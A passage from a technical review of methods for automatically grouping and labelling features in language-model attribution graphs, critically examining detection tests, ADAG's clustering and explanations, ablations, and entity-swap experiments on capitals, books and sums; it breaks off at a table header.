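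The pipeline's lead on feature detection is hard to interpret because the pipeline groups features with similar descriptions, and the test measures whether a member's description resembles the group's. People grouped features for other reasons, including their edges and their role on the prompt. If someone put the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan group because of what it does on that prompt, the group would score lower even though the decision was sensible. The pipeline's lead disappears when the judge sees texts instead of feature descriptions.

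The test is also circular in a second way, because the description that the judge has to find was itself used to write the group description. Random groups have the same overlap, since their descriptions are also written from their members, and they score 22.1 percent when guessing would give 10. The overlap may therefore add some points, but it can't explain a score of 80.8.

However, a mistake shared by several descriptions would go unnoticed. Suppose GPT-5 mini wrongly describes four features as "Scottish places". The pipeline would group them, the group description would mention Scotland, and the judge would match them perfectly. This is a realistic worry, since Deng and colleagues found published descriptions that were badly wrong in this way. Text detection offers some protection because it uses real texts, but the paper doesn't mention reserving texts for the test. The check would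 be more independent if it used texts that GPT-5 mini had not seen when it wrote the descriptions.

Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. With both judges, the pipeline's groups from all features still beat the human groups by more than 26 points on feature detection, while the human groups scored about one point higher on text detection. So the results don't come from GPT-5 mini favouring its own groups as a judge, but changing the judge doesn't remove the overlap between the descriptions.

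### Easy wrong answers

The wrong answers in both tests are ungrouped features. GPT-5 mini is told to leave out grammar, punctuation and anything irrelevant to the prompt when it forms groups, so many of them may be easy to rule out. If the group is "Texas" and the other nine descriptions concern commas, prepositions and the word "the", the judge only needs to pick the one about a place.

The choice of wrong answers may also explain the rise from 81.9 to 93.4 percent when the pipeline sorts all the features instead of the top 200. In the top-200 setting, the ungrouped features presumably include hundreds that the pipeline never sorted, and some of them may well concern Texas. When the pipeline sorts everything, most of those features go into groups and no longer appear as wrong answers, so the groups could seem more distinct even if their quality hadn't changed. Text detection rose by only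 1.5 points with the same change.

More importantly for labels, the wrong answers never come from other named groups. Suppose a graph has groups for Texas, Dallas and Oklahoma, and a poor labeller describes all three as "American places". The judge could still get every question right, because the wrong answers are ungrouped features that aren't about American places. These scores therefore can't show that "Texas" is a better label than "American places". Taking the wrong answers from other groups in the same graph would test this.

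Passing even a hard detection test would be little evidence of what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, then had a language model describe the features and scored the descriptions in a similar way. In the larger models, the scores were often about as high for the random copies as for the trained ones. Many features of the random copies responded to only one or a few tokens, which made them easy to describe. A description can therefore predict when a feature is active even if the network computes nothing useful with it.

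### Finding the missing state

The capitals task provides better evidence, because the correct intermediate step is known in advance. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 with a US state as the unstated step and 50 with a country. Their pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the features were in the graph but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

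This is a good result for a method that uses few resources, but the labeller, GPT-5 mini, saw the full prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, so it could have worked out "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin". The instructions forbid taking group names from the prompt or answer, though a language model may not follow this rule perfectly. They also require it to preserve intermediate reasoning steps and lean towards keeping neighbouring states and nearby countries, which suits this task especially well. Running the pipeline with the prompt hidden would show how much the context contributes.

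An intervention gives some independent support. When Patel and colleagues set the activations of the state or country group to zero, the probability of the correct capital fell. When they doubled the activations, it rose. Both effects occurred on prompts Gemma had answered correctly and on prompts it had got wrong. Setting activations to zero is an ordinary ablation, unlike the negative multiples in the earlier experiments, so the fall is evidence that the group is necessary for predicting the capital.

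But the paper doesn't report the same test on random groups or on the other groups in each graph. All of these features were in the graph because they had a large estimated influence on the output, so ablating a "capital" group might lower the probability of "Austin" just as much. The paper also doesn't report which answers replaced "Austin". If the label "Texas" is right, suppressing the group should favour other capitals rather than words in general, as inhibiting "Dallas" did in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

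The pipeline worked less well on Gemma's ordinary neurons than on transcoder features. On the capitals prompts, it put 60.2 percent of transcoder features into groups, but only 21.6 percent of neurons. For "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", it found a Vermont group only among the transcoder features. Many neurons may have no single meaning that a short description can capture.

Patel and colleagues also used the method to search for unexpected behaviour. They annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had a stronger model rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained several groups about rivers, although the passage hadn't mentioned water. When they let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They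 suggest that the model was planning ahead, but river features might also be active because "North Fork" is a common name for a river. They report no intervention on this graph that could distinguish these explanations.

### Addition

Patel and colleagues tested their labels on about 200 sums of two- or three-digit numbers. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path computes the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, while others estimate the total. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by inhibiting the features for the final 6, which changed only the final digit of the model's answer, from 95 to 98.

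The pipeline found almost nothing of this kind in Gemma. It produced 1,885 groups, and a language model classified their names. About 65 percent of the names described tokens in the prompt, such as "plus sign", and 29 percent meant something like "say a number". Only 12 names, or 0.6 percent, described a step in the arithmetic. The earlier work studied other models, so Gemma may lack such clear paths, but names like "year digits" would explain a sum poorly in any case.

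Patel and colleagues conclude that detection scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. On 20 of these graphs, feature detection was 87 percent, higher than for the human groups on the 15 earlier graphs, and text detection was 70 percent. The members of a "plus sign" group resemble each other, so a judge can easily tell them from other features.

People make similar mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a feature for "6 + 9" for one that represents totals ending in 5, because of what followed it in the texts. They corrected such errors by plotting each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plot showed that this feature responded to numbers ending in 6 and 9, but not to other pairs whose totals end in 5.

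## Labels built from what drives a group and what it promotes

Patel and colleagues had a language model group features by their descriptions, so a wrong description could put a feature in the wrong group. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated pipeline of the same name that clusters neurons before a language model describes each cluster. The pipeline measures which prompt tokens drive each neuron and which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely, then clusters neurons that are alike in both respects.

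ADAG works on ordinary MLP neurons, and most of its experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, it traces back from the model's five most likely next tokens and keeps the neurons that account for at least 0.5 percent of those tokens' summed logits.

### Two attribution profiles

A neuron's input profile has one number for each token in the prompt, and its output profile has one number for each candidate next token:

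input attribution to token i = xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = h × ∂yⱼ/∂h

Here h is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector that represents token i at the start of the model, and yⱼ is the logit of candidate j. As in other attribution scores, each number is a value times a gradient. A negative contribution means the neuron lowers that candidate's logit.

Because these effects are rarely linear, ADAG computes the gradients on a simplified copy of the model that freezes each nonlinear step at its value on that prompt. ADAG also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, so the total attribution stays the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues found in their earlier paper on neuron circuits that this method picks out important neurons better than integrated gradients, a common alternative, and uses one backward pass instead of ten.

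Like the transcoder graphs, this copy holds attention fixed, so the word "capital" gets no credit for making a head attend to "Dallas".

### What top-activating text leaves out

Researchers mark the tokens where a neuron's activation peaks in its top-activating texts, but these can be far from the tokens that caused the activation. For example, a neuron may peak at "Answer" because of the word "Dallas" several tokens earlier.

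Arora and colleagues measured how common this is. They took 128 random neurons from each layer, found the 20 passages that activated each one most, and computed the input profiles. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. They also identified the neuron in each layer that contributed most to each next-token prediction. In the first layer, more than half of these neurons were at a token before the one where the model made the prediction. These figures exclude the start-of-text marker, which receives most of the input attribution in later layers.

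Top-activating texts also show little about a neuron's effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The texts would look the same in both cases.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Together, the two topics suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but neither topic is a good label on its own.

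They compared input-based and output-based descriptions by hand for 100 autoencoder features whose descriptions had already passed tests on inputs and outputs. The two descriptions were similar for 41 percent of the features. For 23 percent they covered different but compatible aspects, for another 23 percent the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for 13 percent they had no clear relation. So a label based only on inputs would have been incomplete or too narrow for nearly half of these features. Descriptions that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both input and output tests.

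### Scoring a pair of neurons

To decide whether two neurons belong together, ADAG first computes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles. Cosine similarity is 1 when two profiles are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. Combining the two similarities is difficult.

Suppose neuron A's input attributions are 1 for "state" and 3 for "Dallas", and neuron B's are 1 and 2. Their input similarity is

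(1×1 + 3×2) / (√10 × √5) = 0.99.

Now suppose that A raises "Austin" by 2 and "Texas" by 1, while B lowers "Austin" by 1 and "Texas" by 2. Their output similarity is

(2×(−1) + 1×(−2)) / (√5 × √5) = −0.8.

Both neurons respond to Dallas, but one promotes the answers that the other suppresses. If they were in the same cluster, ablating that cluster would remove two effects that partly cancel, so the cluster might look unimportant.

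The simple average of 0.99 and −0.8 is about 0.1. Spectral clustering needs nonnegative edge weights, and a common fix is to rescale the average from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. This would give the edge between A and B a weight of 0.55, which is fairly strong for two neurons that have opposing effects.

ADAG instead sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

S = 2ab / (a + b),

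where a is the input similarity and b the output similarity. For A and B, b becomes 0, so S is 0 and the pair has no edge. If B had raised "Austin" by 1 and "Texas" by 2, b would be 0.8 and S would be 0.88. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers: similarities of 0.99 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their simple average is 0.55. Two neurons therefore need to agree on both inputs and outputs to get a strong edge.

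The final edge weight is the average of S over the prompts on which both neurons remained after the 0.5 percent cut. A pair that scores 0.9 on its only shared prompt therefore gets the same weight as a pair that averages 0.9 over fifty prompts, although the evidence for the first pair is much weaker.

### How distinct the clusters are

Arora and colleagues tested the clustering on 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They used three measures:

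- **Size variation** is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. It is 0 when all clusters are equally large.
- **Opposing pairs** are pairs of neurons in the same cluster whose output contributions have opposite signs on every candidate token.
- **The silhouette score** compares how far a neuron is from its own cluster with how far it is from the nearest other one.

The silhouette score of one neuron is

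s = (n − m) / max(m, n),

where m is its average distance from the other members of its own cluster and n is its average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the score of a whole clustering is the average over its neurons. Near 1, clusters are compact and far apart. Near 0, a typical neuron would fit about as well in the next cluster.

The table compares ADAG's method with two of the alternatives. "Simple average" uses an ordinary mean instead of the harmonic mean, sets negative results to zero, and does not adjust for how strongly connected each neuron is. K-means clusters the profiles directly, after they are joined end to end.

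| Method | Clusters | Size variation | Silhouette | Opposing pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 16 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| ADAG | 64 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0 |
| Simple average | 16 | 1.79 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Simple average | 64 | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2 |
| K-means | 16 | 2.97 | −0.06 | 14.4 |
| K-means | 64 | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3 |

ADAG almost eliminates opposing pairs, but the harmonic mean is meant to do that, so the result mainly confirms that the method works as intended. The comparison also slightly favors ADAG. The other method's size variation of 2.97 across 16 clusters would result if one cluster held about three quarters of the neurons, and a cluster that large would almost certainly contain neurons that oppose each other.

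The silhouette scores are the weak point. If a neuron's average distance from the nearest other cluster is 0.50, its average distance from its own cluster would be 0.465 at a score of 0.07 and about 0.41 at a score of 0.19. These clusters overlap heavily, so the boundary between, say, a "state names" cluster and a "state capitals" cluster is partly arbitrary.

The researchers also set the number of clusters by hand, and this number affects which labels are possible. They used 64 for the capitals questions, 20 for prompts about medical advice and 256 for sums. With 64 clusters for 50 questions, nearly every state can have its own cluster, and many do, with labels such as "Hawaii Honolulu" and "Kansas Wichita". With 16 clusters, most states would have to share. A "Texas" cluster is therefore partly a result of the number chosen, much as the resolution setting in Leiden can split "nouns" to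 produce "plural nouns".

### Explainers and simulators

ADAG describes the clusters with a method adapted from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). That paper used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. One copy of GPT-4, the explainer, received texts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote an explanation. A second copy, the simulator, received only the explanation and a text, and predicted the activation at each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

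For example, suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. If the simulator predicts 0, 2, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.98. If it predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is −0.33. Correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall in the right places, regardless of their scale.

Most explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of these neurons. They were active on only 64 percent of the examples that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the examples on which the neurons were active. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Huang and colleagues also intervened on the neurons and found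 no evidence that the model used them to represent the concepts in their explanations.

The high scores came partly from the choice of test texts. Bills and colleagues used five texts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. If an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000, ten such texts will rarely include "2001", so the mistake will rarely lower the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested scoring methods by making drastic changes to the concept labels, such as deleting half of them at random, and checking whether the score fell. Correlation passed when they computed it on the full data but failed with this mixture of top and random texts.

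Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, made the method cheaper by training small models for both roles. They also had the explainer write many candidate descriptions and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron, five candidates scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The highest-scoring description was that the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and the lowest-scoring was that it responds to technical information. A single attempt would probably have produced a useless description.

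ADAG uses these trained models to describe what drives a cluster. Claude Haiku 4.5 is both explainer and simulator for what the cluster promotes, and as simulator it predicts a score from −10 to 10 for each candidate next token. ADAG computes the correlation over all the prompts, which avoids the problem with random texts. But the prompts in the capitals test are all versions of the same question, so a high score there is not evidence that the description would hold on ordinary text.

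### People and models on the same groups

Arora and colleagues tested this part of the pipeline on eight hand-assembled groups of neurons from the Dallas prompt. An expert and the explainer models described each group from the same evidence, and the simulators scored both sets of descriptions. The table gives the average correlation over the eight groups and the individual correlations for three of them.

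| Group | Inputs: person | Inputs: model | Outputs: person | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight (average) | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |

The two are each ahead on four of the eight groups for inputs, but the model is ahead on seven groups for outputs and tied on the eighth.

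The model had some advantages, though. It wrote 20 descriptions for each group, and ADAG kept the one that scored best, apparently reporting its score on the same prompts used to choose it. Choi and colleagues used separate texts for the two steps. A person who could submit 20 descriptions and keep the best would also score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5 also both wrote the output descriptions and ran the simulations that scored them. It may follow its own wording more accurately than a person's, which could explain some of the lead on outputs.

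These eight groups were also easier to describe than most, because people had picked their neurons for having meaningful descriptions. Some descriptions of ADAG's own clusters are much worse. The input description for the Dallas cluster, for example, mentions "hard drinks" and Virginia Beach as well as Dallas.

ADAG then has Claude Opus 4.6 read the best input and output descriptions for every cluster and condense each pair into a label of one to three words. The simulators score only the long descriptions, not the short labels that readers see in the finished graph.

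The labels can change a lot even when the cluster stays the same. The paper's appendix lists the capitals clusters twice, with different labels. One cluster is labeled "Los Angeles California" in the first list and "state tokens" in the second. Another is labeled "western state capitals" in the first and "Montana capitals" in the second. The Dallas cluster's label differs only in word order ("Dallas Texas" and "Texas Dallas"). A reader who saw only one list could not tell which labels were reliable.

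### Removing the clusters one at a time

Ablation checks the labels more directly. On the Dallas prompt, Llama gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Arora and colleagues zeroed the neurons in each of 25 clusters, one cluster at a time, and recorded the new probabilities.

Removing the cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. This fits the label, since the model still gave the right state but no longer named its capital. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster cut "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent and "Atlanta" to 11.8 percent. Since "Oklahoma" can be the start of "Oklahoma City", the model seems to have kept the information that the answer is a capital but lost some of the information about which state.

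Removing the cluster "capital city initiation" lowered "Austin" to 87.9 percent. The other 22 ablations left it between 94.1 and 98.4 percent. The highest figure came from removing a cluster labelled as suppressing southern capitals. This result fits the label, though the change is small.

The paper reports no matched random control. The 22 clusters with little effect partly make up for this, because their neurons also have a high estimated influence on the answers to these questions. Removing just any group of influential neurons therefore probably wouldn't turn "Austin" into "Texas". But these clusters differ from the two effective ones in size and in total influence on this prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage those differences caused.

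A cluster's effect may also come mostly from one of its members. In their earlier paper, Arora and colleagues scaled a single neuron in the "say a capital" group up and down on all 50 questions. On most of them, changing this neuron alone made the state the top answer instead of its capital. *ADAG* doesn't test the members of "capital city first token" separately, so it is unclear whether the cluster works as a group.

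The same ablations on two other questions give mixed support for the labels. When the question asked for the capital of the state containing Los Angeles, removing "capital city first token" again produced the name of the state, with "California" at 87.1 percent. But removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1 percent, only a few points lower than after most other ablations. If that label is right, the model must have another way to identify California.

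When the model was asked for the capital of Georgia, most ablations left it preferring the wrong answer, "Georgia", to "Atlanta", typically by about 63 percent to 34. Removing the cluster "Georgia Savannah" raised "Georgia" to 75.8 percent and cut "Atlanta" to 5.5 percent. The cluster affects the answer, but someone who knew only its label would probably have expected "Georgia" to become less likely. Removing the cluster "state name bias" cut "Georgia" to 34.0 percent and made "Atlanta" the top answer, as its label suggests.

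ADAG also produced a misleading label in a larger model, Qwen3 32B, where it called one cluster "Sacramento S-capitals." Removing that cluster on the Dallas prompt reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 1.0 percent, even though Austin isn't Sacramento and doesn't begin with *s*. Arora and colleagues describe the cluster as a broad one for capitals, so the short label seems to reflect a few striking examples rather than the general pattern.

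They also ran the pipeline on addition, using all 10,000 sums in their dataset. Its labels were much more informative than those Patel and colleagues' pipeline gave for sums in Gemma, although the two studies used different models. For 18 + 24, the cluster labels included "sums near 42" and "correct even operand sums". Plots of each cluster's attribution over all the sums supported both labels. The first cluster contributed mainly when the total was near 40 or 140, and the second mainly when the total was even.

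Yet neither removing nor doubling any of the more than 50 clusters in the graph changed the model's top answer, 42. Removing "sums near 42" left that answer's probability at 93.8 percent, about the same as after most other ablations, and doubling the cluster lowered it to 89.1 percent. Removing "correct even operand sums" had a small effect that fit its label, raising the odd numbers 41 and 43 to 2.8 and 1.5 percent, when they hardly appeared after the other ablations. Llama may compute sums through many overlapping clusters, in which case removing one at a time would miss most of their combined effect.

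In an experiment on harmful medical advice, switching off one cluster labelled as safety deflection reduced harmful answers, although its label suggests they would increase.

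## Testing labels by swapping one entity for another

If a group of features represents Texas, replacing it with a group for another state should make the model answer with that state's capital instead. Lindsey and colleagues tried this by hand on one prompt, where swapping in California features changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025, revised June 2026), Birardi and Paulo tried it on 2,762 pairs of entities, using fixed rules to form and name the groups.

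Their prompts come in four sets, and each prompt leaves out a middle step. The correct answer is the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of the painter of a painting. The model is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, and the features come from a cross-layer transcoder.

### Naming a feature from probe prompts

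The pipeline makes an attribution graph for one prompt and keeps its most influential features, usually 200 to 700. A language model then writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, worded much like the original. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline measures every feature's activation on every probe and records where each feature is most active.

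One feature in layer 20 is most active on the word "is" in many contexts, and its highest activation is on an "is" shortly before the word "capital". The model hasn't processed "capital" at that point, so the feature is likely helping to predict that word, and the pipeline labels it "Say (capital)". Someone who saw only the highlighted token would probably label it an "is" detector.

The rules rely on a list of 87 function words, such as "is", "the" and "of", and treat other words as content words. Each feature gets the first role whose conditions it meets:

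1. Dictionary features have a single peak token across the probes, and peak on it in at least 80 percent of the probes that contain it.
2. "Say" features peak on function words in at least 90 percent of the probes where they are active. Their highest activation on a function word must also exceed their highest on a content word by at least half of their overall maximum, and they must be in layer 7 or later.
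3. Relationship features are active across much of a probe. The test is (peak − mean) / peak, whose median over the probes must be below 0.45. A feature with a peak of 10 and a mean of 6 scores 0.4, so it qualifies.
4. Concept features are most of the rest, including any remaining features in layers 0 to 3.

The pipeline excludes any remaining features. It names a dictionary or concept feature after the content word on which the feature is most active, and gives a relationship feature a name such as "(capital) related". To name a "say" feature, it searches up to seven tokens away for the content word that the function word introduces, going forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

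This method doesn't use a language model to describe features, so it avoids the kind of wrong description that misled Deng and colleagues. The published description of one feature was "AssemblyCulture", but the pipeline named it "(Texas) related", and its top text was a Texas government document.

The names can also be wrong, because the pipeline infers what a "say" feature promotes from where the feature is active, without checking which tokens it makes more likely. For example, Lindsey and colleagues describe a feature that is active just before "Austin" but suppresses it. The pipeline could easily name this feature "Say (Austin)".

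The names can also be too specific, because the probes for one prompt mention only one state and one capital. When Birardi and Paulo compared the graphs for Dallas and Oakland, 15 features named "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph were named "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, and four "Texas" features became "California" features. They count these changes as appropriate, but a feature active before both capitals probably promotes capitals in general, so "say a capital" would describe it better.

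The exact thresholds seem to matter less. Changing any one of the four main thresholds by 10 percent changed the roles of at most 1.5 percent of features, although Birardi and Paulo did not formally test how the thresholds affect the swaps. Their paper also describes a filter that drops features whose role or name is consistent in fewer than 60 percent of probes. Friedman and Song (2026) reused the rules in *Circuit-Diff* and found that the released code lacks this filter.

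### How much of the graph the groups cover

Two scores from Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of an attribution graph its features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features, not error nodes. The completeness score, which gives partial credit, is the share of incoming edge weight that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

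Suppose the output gets 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node. Suppose also that the feature gets 60 percent of its input from tokens and 40 percent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) / 1.8, or about 0.71.

Birardi and Paulo score a set of groups by treating every ungrouped feature as an error node. Over 82 entities, the groups averaged 0.69 for replacement and 0.89 for completeness, so they cover most of what the graphs explain. These scores are not evidence for the groups' names, because they depend on which features are grouped and hardly at all on how those features are divided or what the groups are called. In an early write-up of the project, Birardi found that two other ways of clustering the same features scored almost the same.

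### Making the swap

In a swap, researchers take a prompt about one entity, the source, and try to make the model give the answer for another, the target. In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne, and the model answers "Indianapolis". The researchers suppress the groups named for Indiana and its capital and amplify those named for Minnesota and its capital. The model then starts its answer with "St", for Saint Paul.

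By default, they multiply the target features' contributions by 20 and the source features' contributions by −2, so that the source features push against what they usually promote. They let attention, which is fixed in the graphs, respond to these changes. This makes the test harder than one that mostly confirms the graph's own edges.

A swap counts as a hit if any distinctive word of the target answer appears in the model's next ten tokens, or if the first of those tokens forms part of the answer. "Mark" therefore counts for "Mark Zuckerberg", and naming only the state would count when the target is Oklahoma City. Birardi and Paulo loosened the rule after reading outputs that a stricter one had marked as misses, but they applied the looser rule equally to the controls.

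There are two main controls. The first uses random features from outside all the named groups, with as many in each layer as the labelled set has. Labelled features could still work better than these only because they have more influence on the output. The second control therefore takes each entity's most influential features, in order, until their total influence matches that of the labelled set. This requires fewer features than the labelled set contains, so neither control matches both number and influence.

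### Hits, and how much searching they took

The hit rates are 72.8 percent for states, 77.8 for books, 41.7 for products and 18.9 for paintings. These are the best results from a search over which groups to use and how strongly to amplify them.

Each prompt has three kinds of group, one each for the input (the city), the middle step (the state) and the answer (the capital). This gives seven possible combinations. The table shows the hit rate, in percent, as the search expands.

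| Prompts | Pairs | All three kinds, default strength | Best single combination | Best combination for each pair | Plus strength search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2,450 | 31.4 | 43.6 | 69.8 | 72.8 |
| Books | 90 | 6.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 77.8 |
| Products | 132 | 23.5 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 18.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from choosing the combination of groups. Leaving out the group for what the model reads worked best for states, books and products. Including it can spoil the output. When all three kinds of group were used to swap Minnesota for Florida, the output began with "Beach". Deciding in advance to use only the groups for the middle step and the answer would have given 43.6, 66.7, 34.1 and 1.1 percent. These figures are better than the headline ones for estimating how well the labels would work on a new pair, because nobody could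 pick the best combination for that pair afterwards.

The book results are especially good evidence for labels because a label for the middle step, the book, correctly predicted an answer that it didn't mention. Amplifying only the groups named for a book produced its author in 63.3 percent of pairs, while amplifying only the groups named for the author did so in 10.0 percent. In a swap from Holden Caulfield to Katniss Everdeen that used both kinds of groups, the model gave "Suzanne" (for Suzanne Collins) a probability of about 95 percent and went on to name *The Hunger Games*.

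The controls did far worse:

| Prompts | Random, default strength | Random, best of three with search | Matched by influence, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 4.6 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 0.5 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 0.0 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The two random figures for states can't both be right under the stated scoring rule, because the best of three sets can't have a lower hit rate than the average set. The labelled groups also had more chances to succeed, since they were tested in seven combinations, compared with three random sets and one influence-matched set. But if each random attempt on a state had a 4.6 percent chance of success, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed only about 28 percent of the time, well below the labelled groups' 69.8 percent. The labelled groups also did better in all four sets at the default strength, where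 every group had one attempt.

The evidence for paintings is weak. The comparison with influence-matched features covered only 56 pairs, and the labelled groups hit the target in 16.1 percent of them, compared with 7.1 percent for the control (p = 0.23). After the researchers searched for the best strength, random sets also raised the target almost as far above the other possible answers as the labelled groups did. First names are a poor target because "Claude" and "Pablo" have many uses unrelated to painting.

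The p-values for the other three sets are very small, but they were calculated as if the pairs were independent, even though every entity appears in many pairs. The product counts in that test are also consistent with 90 pairs, not the stated 132, which would explain why the test's figure for the labelled groups is 50.0 percent instead of 41.7 percent.

The strength search added little to the best combinations, but it showed that the default strength of 20 was too high for some pairs. When a pair missed at 20, the researchers tried seven strengths from 0.1 to 20 and, if none worked, six more where the output was changing fastest. The successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. For example, when Ohio was swapped for Oklahoma at 20, the output began with a fragment of computer code, but the same swap at 5 was a hit. Raising the strength to between 50 and 200 turned none of 80 near misses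 into hits.

A label that holds at one strength may fail at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes features whose top-activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Steering them gave one model a contemplative voice and made another write as a collective "we". The label fit the texts that activated the features but didn't fully describe the features' effects. Birardi and Paulo searched for a strength that produced the target answer. This can show that a group is able to produce the answer, but not that it does so across a normal range of activity.

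### Suppressing an answer and redirecting it

At the default settings, random features removed the original answer more often than labelled groups did, except for states. The answer disappeared in 88.1 percent of random runs for books, 87.4 percent for products and 74.4 percent for paintings, compared with 64.4, 64.4 and 37.8 percent with labelled groups. For states, it disappeared in 83.4 percent of runs with random features and 92.8 percent with labelled groups.

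Birardi and Paulo explain that suppressing an answer requires only enough features to disrupt the source, whereas producing a particular new answer requires features that carry that answer's identity. This explains the low hit rate of random features, but not why random features would suppress the original answer more often than features chosen for the source entity.

A likely reason is that these runs also amplified the target side by a factor of 20. Amplifying many unrelated features that strongly can turn the output into nonsense, which rarely contains the original answer. With labelled features, the model may still output a painter's name, which can be the original one. In a swap from *Girl with a Pearl Earring* to *Guernica*, "Johannes" (for Vermeer) returned with a probability of about 50 percent two tokens later. Each run suppressed some features and amplified others, so the figures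 don't show the effect of suppression alone.

The choice of random control probably matters here too. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared feature directions with random directions that distorted the model's internal state by the same amount. In all three models tested, only the feature directions hurt performance on unrelated tasks. Birardi and Paulo's controls are real features, which probably disrupt the model more than random directions would.

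The disappearance of "Austin" is therefore poor evidence for the label "Texas". Even with labelled groups, at least 61 percent of the default state swaps removed the original answer without producing the target. Patel and colleagues suppressed and amplified their state groups but did not swap in a second state, so they tested a weaker prediction.

Friedman and Song found a similar difference by another method. They edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B to change a single fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and compared the attribution graphs from before and after the edit. They then, in the unedited model, steered the features that had appeared or disappeared. They did this for 24 edits. For comparison, they also steered the same number of features chosen only for their influence.

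Friedman and Song's selected features suppressed the old answer about as well as the influential ones, lowering its logit by 42.4 compared with 41.3. The selected features were better at promoting the new answer, raising its logit by 9.98 compared with 5.90. With a stricter selection, the influential features were better at suppressing (35.3 against 24.8), but the selected ones were still better at promoting (8.16 against 4.94). Friedman and Song chose the best steering strength and range of layers for each set, and they did not test any labels. Still, the results support the view that promoting a specific answer depends more on having the right features than suppressing one does.

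Ablation can be more informative when the outcome is specific and the control is well matched. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports ablating 26 features associated with a model explicitly correcting itself during steering. This lowered the rate of such corrections from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Ablating random features that were active equally often and equally strongly raised the rate to 4.2 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Both ablations had similar effects on the quality of the model's first attempt, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference.

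### The pipeline's groups against a person's

Birardi and Paulo compared their feature groups with a person's on one target. The person had picked 22 features from the Dallas graph and sorted them into five named groups. Birardi and Paulo used the prompts for the 49 states other than Texas and tried to change each answer to "Austin". The pipeline chose which source features to suppress. These were the same in every condition, and only the amplified features differed.

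| Features amplified | States changed to Austin, of 49 | Successful attempts (%) | Average features per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
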